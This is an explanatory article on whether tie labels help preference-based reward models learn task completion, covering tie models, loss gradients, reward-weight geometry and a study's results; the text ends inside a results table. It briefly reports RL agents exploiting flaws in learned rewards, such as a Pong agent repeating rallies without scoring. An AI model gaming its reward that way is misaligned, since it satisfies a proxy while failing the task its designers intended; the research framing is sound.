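# Do indifference labels tell a reward model anything about task completion?

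## What is an indifference label, and how does a reward model learn from it?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An engineer usually writes the reward as a formula, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the formula with a teacher. The teacher watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. A neural network learns from many such answers to assign rewards, and the agent trains on those rewards.

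An indifference label is an answer that two clips are equally good. It is also called an equal preference or a *tie*, while an answer that picks a side is a *strict preference*. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot that asks its owner to choose between two ways of reaching for a plate, one at 4.9 metres per second and one at 5.1. Hardly anyone could see the difference, so the natural answer is a tie. Some engineers discard ties as noise, while others train on them because they believe ties carry information about the task. This choice can affect most of the data. In one simulated task in *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024), more than 95% of the teacher's answers were ties.

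### The training loop

The unit of comparison is the *segment*, a short sequence of states and actions. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a segment was a film clip one to two seconds long. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted in its environment and adjusted its behaviour to earn more predicted reward.
2. The software picked pairs of segments from what the agent had done and sent them to a teacher.
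3. The *reward model*, the network that predicts reward, adjusted its weights to fit all the answers so far.

As the agent improves, it produces new kinds of behaviour, the teacher judges them, and the reward model changes again. The contractors who served as teachers took three to five seconds per answer on average, and gave 700 answers for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. The loop can also run just once. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed store of recorded behaviour and crowdsourced answers, fits the reward model, adds the model's predicted rewards to the recordings, and trains the agent on the result.

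To fit a reward model, one needs a rule that turns predicted rewards into predicted answers. Nearly everyone uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the predicted *returns* of the two segments, meaning the sums of the predicted rewards over their steps, and let $d = R_1 - R_2$ be the gap between them. The chance that the teacher prefers the first segment is then

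$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

A gap of zero gives a 50% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 10 gives nearly 100%. Chess Elo ratings work on the same principle, with the difference in points as the gap. Only the gap enters the formula, so the comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards. Christiano and colleagues set that level by shifting the predicted rewards to an average of zero.

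The teacher's answer becomes a number $y$: 1 if the first segment is better, 0 if the second is. Training then minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which is large when the model gave a low chance to the answer that the teacher chose:

$$L = -\,y \log P(1 \succ 2) - (1-y)\log P(2 \succ 1).$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to the gap is $P(1 \succ 2) - y$, the predicted chance minus the label. Suppose the model predicts a gap of 2, which gives the first segment a 0.88 chance of being preferred. If the teacher prefers the first segment, the derivative is 0.88 − 1 = −0.12, and training widens the gap a little. If the teacher prefers the second, the derivative is 0.88, and training narrows the gap much more strongly. The size of the derivative measures how strongly a single answer affects the reward model, so it can be used to compare different treatments of ties.

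### Ties, skipped questions and simulated teachers

A tie is a judgement that two segments are equally good, which is different from a refusal to judge. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a button for each case, alongside "left" and "right": one for segments that are equally good and another for segments the contractor could not compare. The training data included the "equally good" answers but not the "cannot compare" answers. More recently, Yuan and colleagues made the same distinction in an example of annotator disagreement, where four people watch the same pair and two take opposite sides, one calls the segments equal and one gives no label.

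The meaning of a tie depends on what the teacher was asked. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of two imagined paths through a maze, one that reaches the goal in three steps by cutting through a wall and one that takes seven steps without crossing any walls. The same person may choose the short path when asked which does better at the task and the long path when asked which is more realistic. An answer of "equal" would likewise apply only to the question asked.

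Most of the evidence on ties comes from *simulated teachers*, programs that answer comparisons from the task's true reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, uses them because human answers come too slowly for anyone to compare many algorithms. Lee and colleagues ran each method ten times, and on one walking task each run had a budget of 2,000 questions. A single condition there would need 20,000 human answers, or 17 to 28 hours of work at the pace of the 2017 contractors. Simulated teachers also let experimenters measure how much of the true reward the trained agent earns, which they can't do with a human teacher because nobody can look up a person's reward function.

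A program that always prefers the higher return is a poor imitation of a person, so Lee and colleagues gave theirs a set of human failings. It can choose at random to some degree, make mistakes, weigh the end of a clip more than the beginning, skip questions, or call a tie. The last two follow separate rules:

- The program skips the question if even the better of the two segments has a true return below a skip threshold.
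- It answers "equal" if the two true returns differ by less than a *tie threshold*, written $\delta_{\text{equal}}$.

The skip rule therefore depends on the segments' returns, and the tie rule only on the difference between them. Two attempts with the same very low return would meet both conditions. The program checks the skip rule first, so it would discard the pair if both rules were active. But the benchmark tests one teacher flaw at a time, so the "Equal" teacher, which labels ties, has a skip threshold of zero. Where returns are never negative, this teacher labels the pair as equal and keeps it in the data.

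The threshold needs a scale, because one task may pay out a few points per episode and another a thousand. Liu and colleagues set it as

$$\delta_{\text{equal}} = 0.1 \times \text{average return} \times \frac{\text{segment length}}{\text{episode length}}.$$

If an agent earns an average of 500 points in a 1,000-step episode, a typical 50-step segment earns 25 points, and the teacher labels two segments a tie when they are within 2.5 points of each other. This threshold rises with the average return as the agent learns, so a difference that produced a strict preference early in training may count as a tie later.

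A simulated teacher answers "equal" only when the two returns are close, so its ties are always correct. A person who gives the same answer may mean something else, or may not have looked carefully. An experiment with a simulated teacher therefore tests whether *correct* ties help, which is the favourable case.

### Ways to treat a tie

**Discarding the label** requires no extra code but wastes the teacher's effort. Developers often do this when they train language models on preferences. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Llama 3, whose developers kept pairs with a clearly better response and dropped pairs of similar ones. The paper argues against this practice by quoting the statisticians Rao and Kupper, who complained in 1967 that a model without ties is "not making full use of the information contained in the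 no-preference class".

The experimenter can remove the "equal" button and force a choice. The idealised teacher in B-Pref has no such button. It prefers the first segment if that one has the higher return and the second otherwise, so an exact tie always goes to the second. A person without the button may choose between tied segments at random. If the reward model predicts a gap of 2, that choice produces, with equal probability, a pull of 0.88 that narrows the gap or a pull of 0.12 that widens it, which averages to a narrowing pull of 0.38. Forced choices on tied pairs therefore still affect the reward model, but with a lot of noise around the average.

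Christiano and colleagues use a **soft label**, which splits the label equally between the two sides, so $y = 0.5$ in the cross-entropy loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap between the two predicted returns is then $P(1 \succ 2) - 0.5$, which is the average that coin-tossing produces, without the noise. The loss is lowest where the gap is zero, so training draws the two predicted returns together. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the three fixed answers with a scale on which the teacher may enter any value from 0 to 1, such as 0.87, and a tie is the midpoint. The soft label remains in use, for example by Yuan and colleagues, who code their crowdsourced answers as 0, 1 and 0.5.

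The Bradley-Terry model gives no probability to a tie, but the loss built on it works with a label of 0.5, and researchers have been training on such labels since 2017. Liu and colleagues are therefore half right to call the model's inability to handle ties a significant limitation.

**Add a tie loss.** Liu and colleagues put the ties in a data set of their own and penalise the squared gap:

$$L_{\text{tie}} = w\,(R_1 - R_2)^2.$$

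Strict preferences keep their cross-entropy loss with weight 1. Liu and colleagues ran ten tasks with four algorithms and set the weight $w$ to 0.05 in 34 of the 40 combinations and to values between 0.01 and 0.04 in the rest.

**Model the tie as an outcome.** The remaining approach changes the choice model so that it has three possible answers with chances that sum to one. Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge's senses have a limit, and that a judge who perceives a difference smaller than some threshold $\alpha$ will declare a tie. In terms of the gap, their model is

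$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha-d}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,P(1 \succ 2)\,P(2 \succ 1).$$

Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" option to their robot's questions and modeled the answers with a *minimum perceivable difference*, $\delta$. Their formulas are the same as Rao and Kupper's, with $\delta$ in place of $\alpha$. When $\delta = 0$, the judge perceives every difference, so the probability of a tie is zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

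Davidson proposed a different model in 1970. He wanted to keep a property of the Bradley-Terry model that Rao and Kupper had given up, namely that the odds of one strict preference against the other depend only on the two items and not on how often the judge calls ties. His formulas are

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu},$$

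where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. In both models a tie is most likely at a gap of zero and becomes rare as the gap grows.

Chen and colleagues set the extra parameter so that two equally good items tie half the time, which means $\alpha \approx 1.1$ for Rao and Kupper's model and $\nu = 1$ for Davidson's. Bıyık and colleagues used $\delta = 1$, which makes equally good items tie 46% of the time. The choice also affects how much the model learns from strict preferences. If a judge could have called a tie and did not, the difference was probably large enough to notice, so the answer should change the model more. When the predicted gap is zero, a strict preference produces a gradient of 0.5 on the gap under the Bradley-Terry model and 0.75 under Rao and Kupper's model with Chen and colleagues' setting.

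### One tied pair, worked through

Suppose the teacher has called two segments equal, but the reward model currently scores the first higher, by 2 in one case and by 10 in another. The table shows how strongly each treatment pulls that gap towards zero, calculated from the formulas above.

| Treatment of the tie | Pull at a gap of 2 | Pull at a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label | 0.38 | 0.50 |
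| Tie loss, weight 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Rao-Kupper, α ≈ 1.1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.23 | 0.49 |

Every treatment except discarding pushes in the same direction, but they respond differently to large errors. The pull of the soft label never exceeds 0.5, while the pull of the tie loss grows in proportion to the gap, without limit. The soft label pulls harder until the gap reaches about 4.9, after which the tie loss does. Gaps that large are not unusual. Lee and colleagues limit the predicted reward of each step to between −1 and 1, so over a 50-step segment, an average difference of 0.2 per step already makes a gap of 10.

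One detail of the 2017 method reverses the soft label's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the human answers at random 10% of the time, so they kept the predicted chances between 5% and 95%. With that correction, the soft label's pull is 0.24 at a gap of 2 and less than 0.001 at a gap of 10. The correction in effect treats a tie that strongly contradicts the reward model's prediction as a human error. Two laboratories can therefore both report that they "used soft labels" but have treated such ties in opposite ways, depending on whether they applied the correction.

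The usual loss averages ties and strict preferences together, so if 95 answers out of 100 are ties, the five strict preferences make up only 5% of the average. Liu and colleagues average each kind separately, then add the results, giving the strict preferences a total weight of 1 and the ties a total weight of 0.05, however many there are of each. Comparing the tie loss with the soft label therefore also compares two ways of weighting the strict preferences. This hardly matters when ties are scarce, but it could matter more than the shape of the penalty when nearly all the answers are ties.

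Christiano and colleagues used a simulated teacher for Atari games that often compared two clips in which the agent scored nothing and labeled them equal. They wrote in a footnote that ties still give the reward model "significant information" as long as they are not too common. This is expert opinion, because they tested removing six other components of their method, including the ensemble of networks and the use of clips longer than one step, but did not test removing ties.

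### What would count as an answer

A tie pulls two predicted returns together, pushing the higher one down and the lower one up with equal force. The label is the same whether both segments failed at the task or both succeeded. One of Liu and colleagues' three research questions was whether learning from ties provides "meaningful information for task completion". Researchers use several measures that bear on this question, but these measure different things.

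The most direct measure of task completion is the *success rate*, the share of attempts in which the agent reaches the goal. It requires a task with a definite goal. Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button, marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Lee et al. and Yuan et al. both report success rates for these tasks.

Walking has no such end point, so researchers use the *true return*, the sum of the task's real rewards over an episode. Lee and colleagues divide it by the return of an agent that trained on the real reward from the start. An agent that earns 600 points where the reference agent earns 900 scores 0.67. Because true return is a matter of degree, a higher one may reflect a steadier gait rather than a newly solved task. The two measures coincide in a few tasks, including the AntMaze tasks that Yuan and colleagues use, where a four-legged robot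 must find its way through a maze and is rewarded only for reaching the goal.

The third kind of measure evaluates the reward model without the agent. Researchers can test how well the model predicts answers it did not see in training, which measures its *fit to the teacher*. If they know the true reward, they can also compare the learned reward with it directly. Liu and colleagues compute the correlation between predicted and true rewards. Bıyık and colleagues, whose reward is a weighted sum of a few features, compute the cosine of the angle between the true and learned weights, which is 1 when they point the same way. Agreement with the true reward and agreement with the teacher are nearly the same when the teacher is simulated, but they may differ when the teacher is a person.

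A reward model that fits its labels better does not always produce a better agent. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited that part. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. An agent can also do better with labels that don't come from the true reward. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, they asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and the agent trained on those answers earned a higher true return than agents trained on simulated answers based on the true reward.

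## What can a tie reveal about success, and what can it never reveal?

A tie can show that a difference between two behaviours does not matter. If a robot fails at its task once at high speed and once at low speed, and the teacher calls the two attempts equal, the teacher probably does not care much about speed. But no number of ties can show which behaviours are successes. Both points follow from geometry when the reward is a weighted sum of a few measured features.

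### Half-spaces and slabs

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses such a reward to learn how a customer wants a robot to serve a drink. An expert chooses the features, for example the robot's distance from its goal. Each path $P$ has a list of feature values $\phi_P$, and its return $w \cdot \phi_P$ is the sum of each feature value times its weight. The robot can compute the features but has to learn the weights.

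If the customer prefers path $P$ to path $Q$, the weights must satisfy

$$w \cdot \Delta \geq 0, \qquad \text{where } \Delta = \phi_P - \phi_Q.$$

The weights that satisfy this inequality form a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Each new answer removes more weights, and the true weights are among those that remain. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) fits its weights entirely from half-spaces because its teacher has only two possible answers. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which of two segments has the higher return, so the method fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 and estimates only its direction.

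A tie with threshold $\delta$ gives a different condition:

$$|w \cdot \Delta| \leq \delta.$$

The weights consistent with a tie form a *slab*, a layer between two parallel boundaries, centred on the weights that make the two returns exactly equal. Its thickness is $2\delta / \lVert\Delta\rVert$, where $\delta$ is the threshold and $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the distance between the two lists of features. A tie between very different segments therefore rules out most weights, while a tie between nearly identical ones may rule out none. With a threshold of zero the slab shrinks to a flat sheet, and *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) treats a tie from a perfectly precise teacher as the equation $w \cdot \Delta = 0$.

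### A robot with two features

Suppose each segment has two features, time at the goal and speed, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight vector has length 1, so it is a direction on a circle, and at the start all 360 degrees are possible. The direction at 0 degrees rewards only time at the goal, 90 degrees rewards only speed, and 180 degrees punishes time at the goal. The tie threshold is 0.1.

The teacher compares two failed segments, (0, 0.9) and (0, 0.1), and labels them equal. They have the same time at the goal but differ by 0.8 in speed, so 0.8 times the speed weight must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, which puts the speed weight between −0.125 and 0.125. Only directions within 7.2 degrees of 0 or 180 degrees remain possible, about 29 degrees out of 360.

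A single tie between two failures thus rules out 92% of the possible reward directions. The remaining directions form two opposite arcs, one in which the robot earns reward for being at the goal and one in which it loses reward for being there. One strict preference, for (1, 0.5) over (0, 0.9), selects the correct arc and leaves about 14 degrees. Without the tie, that preference would leave about 169 degrees, including many directions in which speed counts for more than time at the goal.

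Now suppose the teacher calls (0, 0.5) and (0, 0.45) equal. These two returns differ by at most 0.05 under any weight vector of length 1, so every such vector predicts a tie, and the teacher's answer rules none of them out.

The table shows how much of the circle remains after each answer, depending on how far apart the two segments' features are. It assumes that a teacher who states a strict preference could have called a tie instead.

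| Distance between the segments | Left by a tie | Left by a strict preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 360° | (cannot occur) |
| 0.2 | 120° | 120° |
| 0.4 | 58° | 151° |
| 0.8 | 29° | 166° |

Ties look unusually powerful here because the example has only two features. With 100 features and all directions equally likely, a typical weight would be only about 0.1 in size, so most directions would give the speed feature a small weight. The tie between the two failures would then leave about 79% of the directions possible, instead of 8%. A strict preference between the same two segments would be rarer and more informative than the tie.

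Wilde and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly precise user, a graded answer on a slider never leaves a larger worst-case error than a forced choice on the same question. This guarantee covers an exact tie, which is the middle of the slider. It does not extend to ties with a threshold, because they leave a thick slab of possible weights, which can hold more weights than the half-space left by a forced choice. In the two-feature example, a truthful forced choice would exclude more weights than a tie whenever the segments are less than about 0.14 apart. But the teacher would have to perceive differences below the threshold, and one who can't would have to guess.

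### Why ties alone cannot identify success

The problem of the two arcs is general. If a reward $R$ agrees with a set of ties, so does $-R$, because a pair with a gap of $d$ under $R$ has a gap of $-d$ under $-R$, which is equally far from zero. But if $R$ ranks reaching the goal above failing, $-R$ ranks them the other way round. Collecting more ties cannot distinguish the two rewards, because any tie that fits one also fits the other.

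Modelling the tie as an outcome does not help because, as Chen and colleagues point out, swapping the two items does not change the probability of a tie in either Rao and Kupper's model or Davidson's. The soft label and the squared tie loss have the same symmetry.

A simpler reward, which gives the same amount at every step, also satisfies every tie, because two segments of equal length then always have the same return. The two-feature example ruled this out by requiring weights of length 1, so the weights could not all be zero. An ordinary neural network has no such restriction. If it trained only on ties, it could reach the lowest possible loss by predicting a constant, and an agent trained on that reward would have no reason to choose one action over another.

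Strict preferences remove both problems, and very few may be enough. With $n$ features, $n - 1$ exact ties leave a single line through the origin, provided that each tie adds a new equation. The line contains two opposite directions, and one strict preference determines which is correct. Strict preferences alone can only narrow the region step by step. The methods in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* need a number of answers that grows in proportion to $n \log(nR/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error and $R$ is the radius of the starting region. However, exact ties are rare if the features vary continuously, because two segments picked at random will almost never have equal returns. Exact ties are common only where the task itself creates them, for instance by giving zero reward to every failure.

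### How ties extend a strict preference

If B beats C, and C ties with D, then B should also beat D. Ties can therefore help a reward model learn about success, even though a tie alone doesn't favor either option.

Suppose a teacher who cares only about success compares 100 segments, of which 90 are failures and 10 are successes. There are 900 pairs that contain one success and one failure. A learner that knows only the teacher's answers and keeps only strict preferences would have to ask about all 900, because the order has only two levels and so no strict preference follows from two others. If it also keeps ties, 89 answers can link the failures into one group and 9 can link the successes into another. One strict preference between the groups then settles all 900 pairs, for a total of 99 questions. A real reward model also generalises from the features of the segments, so it would need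 fewer answers in both cases, and the advantage of keeping ties would be smaller.

The inference weakens when the teacher has a threshold. If B beats C by more than $\delta$, and D is within $\delta$ of C, then B still has a higher return than D, although the teacher may call that pair a tie. If D also ties with E, then E may be up to $2\delta$ above C, so B's return may not be higher than E's. The inference therefore holds across only one tie, even when the teacher is a program that applies its threshold perfectly, and human teachers are less consistent than such a program.

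### Noisy teachers and unsurprising ties

People have no sharp threshold for noticing a difference, so a tie makes some weights less probable but rarely rules any out. Under the choice model of Bıyık and colleagues, with a minimum perceivable difference of 1, the probability of a tie falls from 0.46 at equal returns to 0.38 at a gap of 1, 0.22 at a gap of 2 and 0.10 at a gap of 3. The slab of weights that fit a tie therefore has blurred edges. A gap of −3 gives the same probability as a gap of 3, so a tie still doesn't show which trajectory has the higher return.

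How much a robot learns from such a tie depends on what it expected. Suppose the robot gives a 50% chance that two segments are equal and a 50% chance that they differ by 3. The tie is 4.6 times as probable if the segments are equal, so it raises the robot's confidence in equality from 50% to 82%. If the robot had started at 95%, the same answer would have raised its confidence only to about 99%. The robot gains 0.32 bits of information in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

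Bıyık and colleagues let their robot choose its questions by *expected information gain*, which is how much it should expect an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, because the person may be undecided. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot cannot predict.

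Two identical clips show why both terms matter. Whatever the weights are, the person calls the clips equal with probability 0.46 and picks each one with probability 0.27, so both terms equal 1.53 bits and the gain is zero. An older rule called volume removal, which picks the question that is expected to eliminate the most candidate weights, fails on this case. Bıyık and colleagues prove that without an "About Equal" option, the rule gives identical clips its highest possible score.

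For a perfectly precise teacher, the second term disappears and we can express the table above in bits. If all directions are equally likely at first, the two failed segments that are 0.8 apart have an 8% chance of a tie. A tie would provide 3.6 bits and a strict preference 1.1 bits, but because a tie is unlikely, the expected gain from asking is 1.3 bits. The expected gain is higher for a pair that is 0.2 apart, at 1.6 bits, because its three possible answers are equally likely. The pair that is 0.05 apart always produces a tie, so asking about it provides no information.

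A tie can still be informative when the robot's best guess predicted it. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* deliberately asks about pairs that have equal values under its central estimate of the weights. Many of the other weights that remain possible predict a strict preference for such a pair, so a tie would rule them out. A tie is uninformative when almost all the remaining possible weights predict it. In a task where early agents always fail, most ties between failures could soon be uninformative, so the hundredth might add very little to the first ten.

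### Ties and the size of a difference

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even unlimited comparisons from a perfectly precise teacher reveal only the order of the returns. That order is not enough to find the best policy when actions have random results, because the right choice can then depend on how much better one outcome is than another.

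A tie threshold can help identify the better action when the order of returns is not enough. For example, an agent can take a safe action with a return of $m$ or gamble on a coin toss between returns of 0 and 1. The safe action is better if $m = 0.6$ and worse if $m = 0.4$, but the order of the three returns is the same in both cases. If the teacher calls a tie whenever two returns differ by less than 0.45, a return of 0.6 ties with 1 and beats 0, while a return of 0.4 ties with 0 and loses to 1. The ties therefore determine which action is better.

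Random errors can provide the same kind of information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a teacher makes more mistakes when two returns are close, so how often it errs reveals how far apart they are. Skalse and colleagues conclude that such a noisy teacher reveals more about the reward than a precise one, though only if the errors follow the model and the data are unlimited.

Discarding ties would also be harmless with unlimited data. If a precise teacher had judged every pair and the developer kept only the strict preferences, the missing pairs would have to be the ties. In practice the teacher judges a tiny fraction of all pairs, so a discarded tie looks the same as a pair the teacher never judged. The main reason to keep ties is therefore to learn more from a limited number of judgments.

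Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, make this case for language models, where annotators compare written responses. They imagine that some share of the population, say 80%, would prefer the first response. An annotator with two buttons answers 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so the label's variance is 0.16. An annotator who also has a "same as" button, coded as 0.5, could answer 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance is only 0.06. They use this reduction in noise to derive a lower *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how easily a model can fit random labels, and hence a better guarantee on new data. With unlimited data, both kinds of label lead to the same average loss.

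The proof assumes that adding a tie option leaves the average label unchanged. A teacher with a fixed threshold violates it. If 60% of people would prefer the first response but every annotator marks a tie because the difference seems too small, the average label is 0.5 instead of 0.6. The simulated teachers in robotics apply such a threshold, so the theorem does not cover them.

The opposite policy, removing the "equal" button, has a cost that Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate. As *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes, fitting a Bradley-Terry model recovers the true parameters when the answers follow that model. Liu, Ge and Zhu suppose that the answers really follow Rao and Kupper's model, and that people who would have called a tie toss a coin instead. The fitted gap then comes out too small:

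$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}.$$

Here $d$ is the true gap, $\hat d$ is the fitted one, and $\theta$ is $e$ raised to the power of the tie threshold in that model. With a threshold of 1, a true gap of 1 appears as 0.80 and a gap of 3 as 2.61. The soft label, which matches the coin tosses on average, produces the same shrinkage. Discarding the ties enlarges the gap under this model, so a gap of 1 appears as 1.43. Under Davidson's model, discarding them causes no distortion, because the odds between the two strict answers depend only on the gap. Whether discarding ties distorts the reward therefore depends on which model describes real people.

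None of these distortions reverses the order of a pair, so a success that is truly better than a failure still receives the higher reward, as long as the reward model can fit each pair. The distortions matter more when the agent has to weigh one goal against another or take a risk.

### Two failures and two successes

The segments (0, 0.9) and (0, 0.1) both failed, while (1, 0.9) and (1, 0.1) succeeded at the same speeds. Within each pair, success adds the same amount to both returns, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The feature difference is (0, 0.8) for both pairs, so a tie in either pair produces the same slab and rules out the same weights.

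A reward model needs more information to distinguish the two cases, such as a strict preference between one of the segments and a known failure, or a separate question about whether the robot finished the task. The ambiguity does no harm in a linear model with correct labels, because what the model learns about speed is valid in either case.

That lesson can matter for task completion. Suppose successful robots also tend to be fast, and the teacher prefers (1, 0.9) to (0, 0.1). A reward for speed alone explains this preference as well as a reward for reaching the goal does, but an agent trained on the speed reward might move fast without ever reaching the goal. The tie between a fast failure and a slow failure rules out the speed reward, which would make their returns differ by 0.8. A tie between a fast success and a slow success would rule it out too.

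Ties are useful here because they remove *spurious differences*, which are differences in predicted reward caused by something irrelevant to the task. Strict preferences can also do this if the teacher compares a slow success with a fast failure. Early in training, though, successes may be scarce while failures are plentiful. This is the best theoretical reason to expect that ties between failures could help an agent succeed.

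The inference is less safe than the linear model makes it look, because a neural network can reward speed differently near the goal and far from it. It might fit every tie between failures by ignoring speed in those situations, and still reward speed once the robot arrives. Ties between successes would then constrain the network in a way that ties between failures did not, so it would matter which kind the data contain.

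### When ties erase the progress signal

A difference between two failures can be meaningful. One robot may stop just short of the goal while another never leaves its starting point. A teacher who cares only about success would label them equal, but an agent learns much faster if it gets some reward for getting closer.

The standard way to add such a reward is *potential shaping*. An engineer assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, for instance a number that rises as the robot nears the goal. Each step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

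$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Shaping of this kind never changes which policies are optimal. It only provides guidance along the way.

Suppose the potential falls by 0.1 for each metre between the robot and the goal, and ignore the discount. A clip in which the robot moves from 10 metres away to 2 metres away earns 0.8 in shaping reward, and a clip in which it stays at 10 metres earns nothing. If the teacher calls the clips equal, training pulls the gap of 0.8 towards zero. Enough such ties will flatten the potential across all the states that failed robots visit. The resulting reward may describe success accurately and still be very hard to learn from. In a corridor 100 steps long, an agent that follows a progress reward reaches the end in 100 steps, while an agent that steps forward or back at random, and always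 forward at the entrance, takes 10,000 steps on average.

Whether a tie penalises a progress signal depends on the length of the segments compared. Over an attempt that continues indefinitely, the shaping rewards sum to $-\Phi$ of the starting state, so two attempts from the same start receive the same total shaping reward, however close each came to the goal. This is why Skalse and colleagues find that even unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories cannot distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it, provided that the potential is the same at every starting state. A tie between two failed attempts, compared in full, is therefore compatible with a strong progress signal. Over a short clip, the potential of the last state does not cancel, so a tie penalises the signal directly. The same can happen when an attempt stops at a time limit. Most preference-based methods compare short clips,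 so this problem is relevant to them.

The meaning of a tie also depends on the teacher's criterion. If the task gives reward for progress, a simulated teacher will prefer the robot that got closer to the goal. If the task gives reward only at the goal, the same teacher will label every pair of failures a tie. A person might do either, depending on whether they were asked about success or about which robot did better.

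Ties can hide steady progress even when the teacher values it. If the robot's return rises by 0.08 from each clip to the next over ten clips, a teacher with a threshold of 0.1 calls every neighbouring pair equal, although the last clip is 0.72 better than the first. The true returns are consistent with these ties, but the usual training losses pull every neighbouring gap towards zero, so they tend to flatten the whole sequence. Strict preferences between clips that are further apart can preserve the upward trend. A tie loss that penalises only predicted gaps above the threshold could also preserve it, but the developer would have to know the teacher's threshold on the scale of the learned reward.

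## What did the study that asked this question find?

Liu and colleagues answer yes. They added their tie loss to four existing methods on ten simulated tasks, and the average score rose in all 40 combinations of method and task. However, most of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues also don't state what the original methods did with ties, so it is unclear whether the experiment compared using ties with discarding them or compared two ways of using them.

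The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that an agent must move, balance or swing. The maximum score is 1,000 per episode. The teacher is the "Equal" program from B-Pref, which uses the threshold formula given earlier. It answered 200 questions on one task, 1,000 on two others and 400 on the remaining seven. Each method ran five times per task with a different *seed* each time, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

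All four base methods learn a reward from comparisons, but they try to save labels in different ways:

- PEBBLE lets the agent explore before it receives any labels, looking for as many different states as possible. It also recalculates the rewards of all past experience whenever the reward model changes.
- RUNE encourages the agent to explore where the reward model is uncertain.
- MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's own value estimates perform.
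- SeqRank uses transitivity to derive extra preferences from those the teacher gave.

All four methods train the agent with SAC (soft actor-critic), which gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions. Liu and colleagues also ran SAC on the true reward, as an upper bound for the other methods.

### The two failed agents

Liu and colleagues use Point_mass_easy to explain why ties should help. In this task, the agent has to guide a yellow ball to a red area in the centre. They imagine four attempts, A to D. Attempt B earns the highest true return, so the teacher prefers it to the other three, and the reward model learns from those strict preferences where the goal is. Attempts C and D both fail and earn a true return of zero, but the reward model scores them differently. The teacher labels them equal, and the tie loss pulls the two scores together.

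In this example, the reward model learns where the goal is from the strict preferences, and the ties remove false differences between failures, which is how ties can help in principle. Without the ties, if the reward model scores one empty corner above another, the agent will go to the higher-scoring corner and stay there, producing more clips of failure. Once the ties have evened out the reward across the places where the agent fails, only the goal offers a higher reward, and SAC's bonus for varied actions keeps the agent moving until it gets there.

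Point_mass_easy is a good place to look for this effect. Fewer than 5% of the answers were strict preferences, so the reward model had fewer than 20 of them in a budget of 400. PEBBLE's agent averaged 1.25 points per 1,000-step episode, which puts the tie threshold for a 50-step clip at about 0.006 points. Almost any clip that touched the goal would have beaten one that didn't, so most of the ties must have been between failures.

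### The scores

The table averages the four base methods on each task, with averages and standard errors calculated from the results that Liu and colleagues report. Task 1 is Point_mass_easy and task 3 is Hopper_hop, in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward.

| Task | Without the tie loss | With the tie loss | Gain | Standard error of the gain | SAC on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
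| 1 | 1 | 494 | 493 | 68 | 897 |
| 2 | 540 | 911 | 370 | 119 | 900 |
| 3 | 9 | 25 | 16 | 13 | 254 |
| 4 | 651 | 780 | 129 | 106 | 982 |
| 5 | 68 | 87 | 19 | 13 | 958 |
| 6 | 672 | 767 | 94 | 105 | 971 |
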